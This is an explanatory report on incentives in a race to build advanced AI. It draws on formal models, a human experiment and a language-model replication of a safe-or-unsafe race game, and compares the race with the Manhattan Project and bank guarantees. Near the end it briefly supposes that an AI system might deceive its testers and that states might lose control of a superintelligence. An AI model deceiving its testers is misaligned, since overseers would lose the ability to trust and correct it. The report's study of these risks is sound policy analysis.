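Gan measures the incentive to race by how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the race, before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay, while labs following a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would accept 0.25. Impatience accounts for the same 0.25 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the prize.

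Under the common rule, labs cut research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of their compute. The takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 5.8 per cent. If every lab must also spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 per cent.

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore explains a race of that speed but does not predict one. The 69 months and the 5.8 per cent are results that depend on the inputs.

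If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a racing lab's demand for a month of delay falls from 33 times the common rule's to about seven times. The common rule still reduces the chance of catastrophe, to 3.8 per cent. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes labs choose the assumed 50 per cent.

### One careful lab and a larger prize

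If only one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level in the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent. They slow because, with one competitor almost out of the contest, each has a better chance of winning and more to lose in a catastrophe. The overall risk falls to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the first lab cuts its research only to 5 per cent, its rivals slow to 44 per cent and the risk is 65 per cent.

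So one lab's restraint helps even if no other lab copies it, but that lab gives up nearly all its chance of the prize for about a quarter of the possible benefit. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 lets each company choose its own speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

A sponsor can also change how much labs gain from speed. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps if it loses the contest but avoids a catastrophe. If the prize were worth nine times what the losing lab keeps, all three labs would put 95 per cent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81 per cent. If the prize were worth only as much as the losing lab keeps, research would fall to about 8 per cent of compute and the risk to 49 per cent.

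Those calculations change the prize for every lab. A state that backed one developer might enlarge the prize for that developer alone, for example by promising it government business if it came out on top. Gan does not model this, but the paper's equations show how its incentive would change. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's expected payoff, through its chance of the prize, by

κ × Πp(1 − p) ÷ (Πp + B)

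where κ is 0.075, p is the lab's chance of winning, Π is the prize, and B is what the lab keeps either way. The table applies this to one lab, holding its rivals' choices fixed.

| The backed lab's position | Gain from arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|
| Level with its rivals, no backing | 2.5% |
| Level, prize doubled | 3.3% |
| Level, value kept without the prize doubled | 1.7% |
| One year ahead, no change in the prize | 2.1% |
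| One year ahead, prize doubled | 2.6% |

In this model, a lab that is a year ahead gains about a sixth less from moving another month faster. But if the state also doubles the lab's prize for winning, the lab gains slightly more from speed than it would with no lead and no backing. Support that the lab keeps whether or not it wins, such as a long-term contract that doesn't depend on coming first, reduces the gain from speed, provided that the lab would lose the support in a catastrophe.

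Labs would also slow down if none of them could get ahead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all advance together, and Gan finds that they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the result shows that a profit-seeking lab can be careful without having a lead.

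### When a follower gambles

Followers always race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but a real competitor in second place might not. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it can also wait. The two states in this model learn about their risky technology in three steps, and each state has some chance of reaching the next step in every period. At the third step, a state can use the technology without danger. Before that, it can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better.

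In one of the paper's examples, a state runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster each time it uses its most powerful AI, and using a version one step weaker lowers the risk to 1 per cent. A state one step behind has no weaker version to use, so it must either wait or take the 11 per cent risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 per cent risk, so a hostile follower can become safer by drawing level. While the follower is still behind and willing to gamble, the leader may also act early, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster.

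Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider whether other countries should help the leader get further ahead or help the follower catch up. Helping the leader might make the world safer by making the follower give up, and helping the follower might do so by giving it a less reckless way to compete. They prefer reducing enmity between rivals, which never makes matters worse in their model. They also expect, though they haven't modelled it, that corner-cutting would peak just as a race stops being competitive. That adds to the case against a subsidy that produces only a modest lead.

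Paying for safer technology has a drawback here too. In an example with fairly low enmity, when one state is ahead, both avoid using their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent, but both use them if it is below about 17 per cent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements would eventually make it less likely, so a sponsor of safety research has to consider how much safer the technology will become before anyone uses it.

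### The same lead seen from both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause, which removes the risk. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but winning by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The other main quantity is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of a safe victory. A value of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

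Their formulas show how a lead affects each side. The table below gives the smallest loss from a catastrophe that would make each state pause, using one of their settings, in which the winner takes everything and a lead is a large advantage.

| | States level | Leader has an 88% chance if both race |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the other state pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
| Leader, if the other state races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
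| Follower, if the other state pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower, if the other state races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

The lead makes the leader far more willing to pause and the follower far less willing. This leader behaves as the safety argument assumes because in this model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', a lead is useful only for winning.

If the cost of catastrophe is 2 and the states are level, they either both pause, with zero risk, or both race, with a 15 per cent risk, depending on whether they trust each other. With the lead in the table, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The leader's chance of winning drops from 88 to 62 per cent, and the overall risk is 5.7 per cent. The lead therefore makes the risk lower than in a race between level states, but it also rules out a pause by both.

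Roussel and colleagues define the winner's advantage as how much better it is to win than to lose safely. A credible pledge to share the gains, like the windfall clause in Bova and colleagues' model, would shrink it. If it were half as large, the follower would pause at any cost of catastrophe above about 1.3. With the cost still at 2, both states would pause and the risk would fall to zero, even though the lead had not grown.

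## An experiment on players who are ahead or behind

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead makes one state willing to pause and the other determined to race. Elias Fernández Domingos of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and The Anh Han of Teesside University looked for a similar effect in people. They paid volunteers to play a short AI race online between June 2024 and July 2025, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

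The results did not support the hypotheses that the researchers registered before collecting data. These were that players would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. The findings about being ahead or behind come from exploratory analyses run because of those null results, so they are a reason to run another experiment but weak grounds for a policy.

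### How the game worked

Each participant ran a company in a race against one anonymous competitor. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the competitor did. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

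Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 90 per cent maximum, a winner that had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

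When the risk is high, two companies do much better if both play Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, they earn 59 units each if both always play Safe. If both always play Unsafe, they can expect 61 units each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Yet from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both of the riskier groups, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group. That difference is statistically significant, but Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after the first players had behaved differently from their model's predictions.

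### What being ahead did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the competitor's last move. For a player who had last chosen Safe and was about level with the competitor, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 83 per cent higher if the competitor had just played Unsafe.

Position had a weaker effect, which depended on the players' previous choices. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a change of −0.296 in the logarithm of the odds, p = 0.048). For a player who had last chosen Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 to that change, so the net effect of each step ahead is slightly positive, at 0.17.

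The table converts the coefficients into probabilities for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level.

| Player's last choice | Competitor's last choice | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

The first row is the only one where players who fall behind clearly choose Unsafe more often. In the bottom two rows the pattern reverses, but the effect is about the size of the standard errors, so a lead may make no difference to those players. One step is also a large lead in this game, since a player has to choose Unsafe two more times than the competitor to gain it.

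The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, since even the result in the first row depends on the choice of regression. If the regression leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the mixed-effects regression the researchers had planned in advance, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). When they estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe.

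Some of the effect may come from the game's rules rather than from fear of falling behind. A setback hits only a company that wins or ties, so a player who is sure to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns 1.4 units more each round. That player could choose Unsafe after giving up, whereas the gambling follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed* accepts a real chance of disaster in the hope of winning.

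### Leaders who got ahead by cutting corners

Winners in the experiment chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules, because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the competitor. Being ahead was associated with more caution among players whose last choice was Safe, but not among those whose last choice was Unsafe.

The payoffs gave leaders a good reason to stop choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a competitor who always plays Safe earns 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a tie. Choosing Unsafe a second time lowers the average to 89. The best plan against such a competitor is to get slightly ahead and then be careful, which is close to what a front-runner should do under the safety argument. But few competitors always played Safe. Against one who kept choosing Unsafe,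 a player one step ahead could play Safe for one round and stay in front, but a second Safe round would leave the two level.

If real developers behave like these players, a sponsor should pay more attention to what the front-runner has done recently than to how far ahead it is. In a race where companies get ahead by skipping precautions, a state that backs the front-runner will tend to choose the company that skipped the most. But real companies can also get ahead through better researchers or more compute, which the game leaves out, so the front-runner in AI is not necessarily the least careful competitor.

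### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) describes how language models played the same game. The group, which includes Fernández Domingos and Han, first reanalysed the human data and got almost identical coefficients (−0.295 for position, for example). This confirms the original calculation, but it doesn't show that new volunteers would behave the same way. They also found that human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

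Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, people 56 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. Claude Opus 5 came closest to what the payoffs favour, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high.

In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano followed the pattern in the first row of the table, choosing Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. But when the prompt described its company's executive as having a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 per cent of the time and those in last place 50 per cent. For GPT-5.4-nano, rank hardly mattered. Pham and colleagues suspect that selection caused the reversal. Choosing Unsafe helps players get ahead, so those inclined to choose it would be overrepresented among leaders even if being ahead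 changed nobody's behaviour. The same process could explain the bottom two rows of the human table. Pham and colleagues propose controlling for each player's earlier choices or assigning rank at random.

The models' play depended far more on how the executive was described than on whether they were ahead or behind. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models followed the race, and a model that does not know it is behind can hardly react to being behind. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

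### Weightlifters and fund managers

Better evidence on rank comes from people with more at stake. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so the risk they choose can be seen separately from whether they succeed. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same lifter at different stages of the same competition, which largely rules out the possibility that bold athletes simply end up in certain positions.

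Among lifters near the top, those in first place took the least risk. The weight athletes asked for rose steadily from first place to sixth, where an athlete asked for at least 1.8 kg more than when leading, about half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth it fell again, and somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place athletes asked for no more than they would have as leaders. Athletes also added 1.2 kg when they were close behind the next competitor up and well clear of the one below, and took off 1.2 kg when they were far behind the one above and only just ahead of the one below.

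If AI companies behave this way, pushing a rival slightly further back might make it more reckless, and pushing it too far back to catch up might make it less so. In several of the formal models, too, a modest lead is the dangerous case. But weightlifters in sixth place compete against a large field for three medals, and it's hard to say which rank corresponds to an AI developer a few months behind.

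Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders made more mistakes. An athlete attempting the same weight was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first, probably because of the pressure of leading. A front-runner that chooses a more cautious plan might still carry it out badly.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models how competing funds choose their level of risk. In the model, a leader with one rival cuts its risk however small its lead. With two or more rivals, it does so only if its lead is large enough, because there is a greater chance that one of them will get lucky, and the required lead grows with the number of rivals. The experiment's two-player races may therefore make leaders look more cautious than they would be in an industry with several strong developers.

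Data on American funds from 1999 to 2022 partly fit the theory. Funds in the top fifth of their category at mid-year reduced their volatility (how much their returns swing) by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle, and each extra point of lead was associated with a further reduction of 0.63 points. Funds in the bottom fifth also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the theory does not predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds were afraid of being fired. Professional basketball looks more like the first row of the table. *Interim performance information and risk taking in a tournament* (Jane, 2024) found evidence that trailing encourages risky shots and leading discourages them. Laggards may gamble mainly when failure would do them little harm, and a sponsor could influence that by making clear that it would drop a developer after a serious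 accident.

### A subsidy for the player ahead

The AI race experiment had no sponsor, so it can't show what a leader does with public money. It also had only two players, who each received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. Neither player could harm the other by being careless, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both developers and everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should test transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, and whether lagging competitors can be protected from the temptation to catch up by taking risks. Most of these are alternatives to backing the leader.

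A fairly small change to the game would test state backing directly. A coin toss would give one player in each pair a one-step head start, so that the initial lead didn't come from playing Unsafe. In half the pairs, a sponsor would add half a step to that player's progress in every round, whichever option the player chose. By playing Safe, a subsidised leader would move 1.5 steps a round, as fast as a competitor playing Unsafe, and so could keep its lead for the whole race. It could also play Unsafe and move two steps. Comparing pairs with and without a sponsor would show which option subsidised leaders prefer, and whether their competitors became more reckless or gave up.

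In one variation, the sponsor could pay only in rounds when the leader played Safe, which would resemble the rewards in the model by Han and colleagues. In another, the sponsor could announce at the start that it would back whoever was ahead after three rounds. Players would then have a reason to choose Unsafe early to win the subsidy, and that might cancel some of the caution it produced later. A third could have a setback wipe out both players' earnings, which would be closer to the kind of risk that worries people about AI.

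Such an experiment would need more people than the original. The gap in Unsafe play between the 10 and 60 per cent groups was 8 percentage points, about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 135 leaders with the subsidy and 135 without it. Each pair has only one leader, so the experiment would need about 540 participants. Paying them at the original rates would cost less than £4,000.

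## The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out of the race

Players in the AI race experiment always had a competitor. The Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme run by the US Army with British and Canadian help, was building the first atomic bombs when the United States learned in November 1944 that its competitor, Germany, had dropped out of the race.

The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, or $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Around half a million people worked on it at some point, according to Alan Carr, a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). It also had priority for scarce materials. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, could claim the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, whenever a lower one was too slow. An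 army history cited in Makhijani's *“Always” the target?* (1995) found that the project sometimes used more AAA ratings than all other programmes combined.

Fear of Germany justified all this. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, and many of the project's leading physicists were refugees who expected Hitler to use a bomb if he got one. In the racing model's terms, their enmity toward Germany was close to its maximum. In August 1943 the committee overseeing the project warned that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable bomb first, and the United States might have to endure the first attacks before it could retaliate.

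### What the Alsos mission found

Groves created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe, to find out how far Germany had got. Its commander, Boris Pash, entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and the next day found several German physicists in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They told him very little, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, worked out from their letters and memos that Germany had only recently begun its reactor experiments and had not separated a useful quantity of uranium-235, the form of uranium a bomb needs. He judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

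Goudsmit took the news to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science and was then in France. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, asked Bush whether the Allies should attack faster, and lose more lives, to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take a couple more years if he needed to. Groves was more guarded, writing in March 1945 that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. The army's commanders and the bomb project's leaders now knew they had time to spare, but the project did not slow down.

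Germany had given up on a bomb much earlier. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany decided at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, when the American effort was just becoming industrial. State backing widened the American lead, but for about two years the United States was racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

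### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, was the exception. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 where Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler, and the Soviet Union was an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of security at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of spying, admitted it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Colleagues heard instead that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

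Rotblat later asked why so few other scientists had left. The most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the use of the bomb after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let someone else decide on its use. He was one of the few who left, and he may have judged those who stayed a little harshly. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Groves kept each group of scientists ignorant of the wider plans, so some may have known less than Rotblat did.

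Senior officials had been considering Japan as a target for some time. In April 1945 Groves told the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani traces the idea to a meeting in May 1943, at which the project's overseers favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. He admits that the evidence is fragmentary, but the choice of the B-29 later that year also suggests that Japan was the target, since the aircraft was never intended for the European war.

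Officials also had to account for the money. Members of Congress were demanding an investigation in 1944, and Harry Truman, then a senator, had tried to open one. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, said, "If the project succeeds, there won't be any investigation." If it failed, he added, Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, gave Roosevelt much the same warning. The government would judge the project by whether it produced a working weapon before the war ended, and nobody stood to gain from finishing later and more carefully.

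Another, better reason to hurry was that people were still dying in the Pacific war, and a delay of some months could have led to many more deaths. According to the safety argument, a developer without a close rival should relax. Here the rival disappeared, but the other reasons to hurry kept the project going at full speed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual shift in the project's goal from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

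### Risks the project studied and risks it accepted

The most alarming risk came up in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely.

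Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Air can burn only if fusion adds energy faster than the hot gas loses it, and the gas loses energy quickly because its X-rays escape through the transparent air around it. The three physicists calculated both rates at each temperature and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, with a correction for the electrical repulsion between them. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, though the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and they warned that this result might not hold for much larger bombs.

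People have since disagreed about how firmly physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere before the first test. Bethe told John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that it was absolutely clear beforehand that it could not happen. Wiescher and Langanke think that nobody could call it impossible without data, which physicists at Oak Ridge collected only in the early 1950s. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of ignition had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the better calculations, so the number may not mean much.

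Either way, physicists did not need a lead over Germany to investigate the worst risk. They did so three years before the test, when fear of Germany was at its height. The work took a few theorists a modest amount of time and delayed nothing else.

Fallout was different because precautions against it could require delaying the test. Trinity, the first test, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Carr describes serious preparations. In May the scientists blew up 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see how it would spread, and by July 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles stood ready to evacuate nearby towns. But the test could not be postponed to another day. Groves had ordered it for the 16th because Truman, now president, was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a bomb.

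It rained before the Trinity test, and rain could wash radioactive dust out of the cloud and concentrate it on the people below. The test leaders moved the explosion from 4 a.m. to 5.30, when the forecast was "possible but not ideal". This made the test safer but less secret, since more people would be awake to see it. They could delay it by ninety minutes for safety, but not by a day, because that would have interfered with diplomacy.

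Three weeks before the Trinity test, Oppenheimer wrote that nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed. Two days before it, the project's doctors raised the radiation level at which they would evacuate people to 15 roentgens an hour. On the morning of the test, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the explosion. His superiors did not order an evacuation because they believed the area was empty. The next day they found the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, living about a mile from the canyon. The doctors decided against moving them, and later estimated that the family had received 49.4 roentgens in six weeks, roughly ten times what the US Department of Energy now allows a worker in a year. Carr thinks the test was impressively safe for its time, given how little anyone knew about radiation, but Louis Hempelmann, the doctor responsible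 for radiological safety, said decades later that "we were just damn lucky."

Hempelmann's staff also had little power. Scientists returned to the radioactive crater that autumn with guests, including wives and children. Hempelmann wrote that only people with scientific work to do should go in, but he phrased this as a suggestion, and the visits continued.

The schedule is harder to blame for the laboratory's fatal accidents. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin both worked on criticality, the point at which a piece of plutonium sustains a chain reaction. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand, when he dropped one onto it. He died within a month. Nine months later, Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core when the screwdriver he was using to hold it open slipped. He died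 on 30 May 1946. By then the war was over and no other country was close to a bomb. Los Alamos moved such experiments to remote control after Slotin's death, though it could have done so at any time since the surrender.

### Four years ahead of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the American lead lasted about four years. Washington had started protecting that lead before it had a bomb to test. After Strasbourg, Groves kept the Alsos mission in Europe and gave it more staff and equipment. Its main job became keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists away from the Soviets. In March 1945 he had more than 600 American bombers destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, which the Red Army would otherwise have captured. Like export controls, the raid protected the lead by holding the rival back.

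Four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and Carr thinks that one of them, Oscar Seborer, was probably in the control bunker for the countdown at Trinity. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam about a new weapon, Stalin showed no special interest, having known about the project for years. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up his own crash programme to build a bomb.

The United States came closest to using its lead for safety in June 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the talks stalled. Less than three weeks after proposing the plan, the United States exploded another bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

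Work did slow down after the war. Staff and spending fell rapidly from the autumn of 1945, but the country was demobilising, and there is little sign that anyone used the time to make the work safer. The government sped up when the Soviet test ended the American lead, and five months after that test Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The Oak Ridge measurements of nitrogen date from this later period, when larger bombs had made it urgent again to know whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

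### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It called for long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for their supplies to get the Pentagon's top priority rating, a modern version of Groves's AAA rating. Because the money would go to several competitors, such a programme would be more likely to speed them all up than to create one safe front-runner.

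In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that such a project assumes rivals will accept permanent domination rather than act to prevent it. It would also be hard to hide, since satellites can see large data centres. They expected rivals to respond first with spying and covert sabotage, then if necessary with open cyberattacks or strikes on the data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and thought the threat of sabotage could deter any state from a bid for dominance.

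The bomb race gives some support to the view that governments will go to great lengths to stop a rival's project when they are frightened enough. Norwegian commandos working for the Allies blew up part of the plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors, though the raid only slowed the German programme. In December 1944 the Americans sent an agent with a pistol to a lecture in Zurich by the physicist Werner Heisenberg, with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb.

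*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists replies by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) covers the changes MAIM would need to work as a deterrent. A threat of sabotage has to be tied to a line that both sides can recognise in time, and the Allies' two-year mistake about Germany suggests this is difficult. A government might well sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

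In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further, arguing that an American project's lead can't be both safe from attack and large enough to leave time for safety. If a rival can steal the project's research, it keeps pace and the lead disappears. If it can't, it may attack before the project finishes, unless the race is close, in which case there is no time for safety.

The years after 1945 support the first half of Katzke and Futerman's argument better than the second. Soviet spies stole a good deal of information from Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that the United States had only a few bombs, whereas they assume an AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military.

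They also try to explain why states race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. American leaders reasoned in roughly this way about Germany in 1942.

Katzke and Futerman say that states can escape the race by reassuring each other, because each would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Supporters of an American project think that the race is inevitable and that relying on cooperation is dangerously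 naive.

The Manhattan Project is a problem for both sides of this argument. After Strasbourg, the United States had little doubt that Germany was not racing, but it kept building the bomb because it wanted one whether or not anyone else had it. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are right only if leaders believe that superintelligence would seriously endanger the country that built it. Leaders who think they can control it are more likely to do what Washington did in 1944 and keep building, even if they are reassured that China is not racing.

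### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1944 the US government funded and owned the bomb project and was its only customer. It had no domestic competitors or shareholders, so it could have slowed the work whenever it liked. A government that backs a private AI developer has much less control, and current American policy leaves the most capable models in private hands. If a government with complete control did not use its lead for safety, one that has to rely on a company's goodwill seems less likely to do so.

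On the other hand, the bomb's makers had less to gain from extra time than AI developers would. An atomic bomb can't act on its own, and they had used a calculation to deal with the one risk that threatened everybody. No such calculation is available for an AI system that might deceive its testers. The leaders of an AI project would therefore have a much stronger reason than Groves did to use a lead to work on safety, which makes 1944 a weaker precedent than it looks.

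Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors verifying an agreement to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because such a project would stand apart from the rest of the economy. That would probably be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is much less true of companies that train their most advanced models on the same chips they use to serve customers.

Employees of those companies can at least speak out, and many of them signed the 2026 petition for a slowdown. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. If a government moved frontier AI into a classified programme, the people best placed to notice a danger, or the end of a race, would be under the same restriction.

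## German savings banks after losing their state guarantee

The Manhattan Project had no lenders, so nobody outside the government had a financial reason to watch the risks it took. A private company usually has lenders, who watch its risks because they may not get their money back. A state guarantee removes that reason. Economists have studied this effect most closely in banking. One of their best cases began in July 2001, when Germany agreed to stop guaranteeing the debts of its public banks.

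### Two opposite effects of a guarantee

The moral hazard argument against state guarantees is that they encourage banks to take risks. Lenders normally charge a risky bank more interest, but they have no reason to if the state promises to repay them. The bank then keeps the profit when a risky loan pays off, and the state covers the loss when it does not.

The opposing argument is that a guarantee gives a bank more reason to be careful, because it raises the bank's charter value. Charter value, also called franchise value, is what a bank's expected future profits are worth today. A guarantee raises those profits by letting the bank borrow cheaply, and a bank that fails loses them all.

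*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models how a bank's charter value, the value of its future profits, affects its risk-taking. A bank chooses between safe loans and a gamble, which pays more if it succeeds but returns less on average. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank gambles when the extra profit it expects this year is larger than the chance of failure multiplied by its charter value.

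In an invented example, the gamble earns the bank €1 more per €100 of deposits than safe loans would, but has a 10 per cent chance of ruining it. The bank values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's. The table applies the model's condition to these figures.

| Yearly profit on safe loans | Expected gain from gambling | Expected loss of future profits | Bank's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
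| €2.00 | €0.70 | €1.80 | Safe loans |
| €1.00 | €0.80 | €0.90 | Safe loans |
| €0.50 | €0.85 | €0.45 | Gamble |

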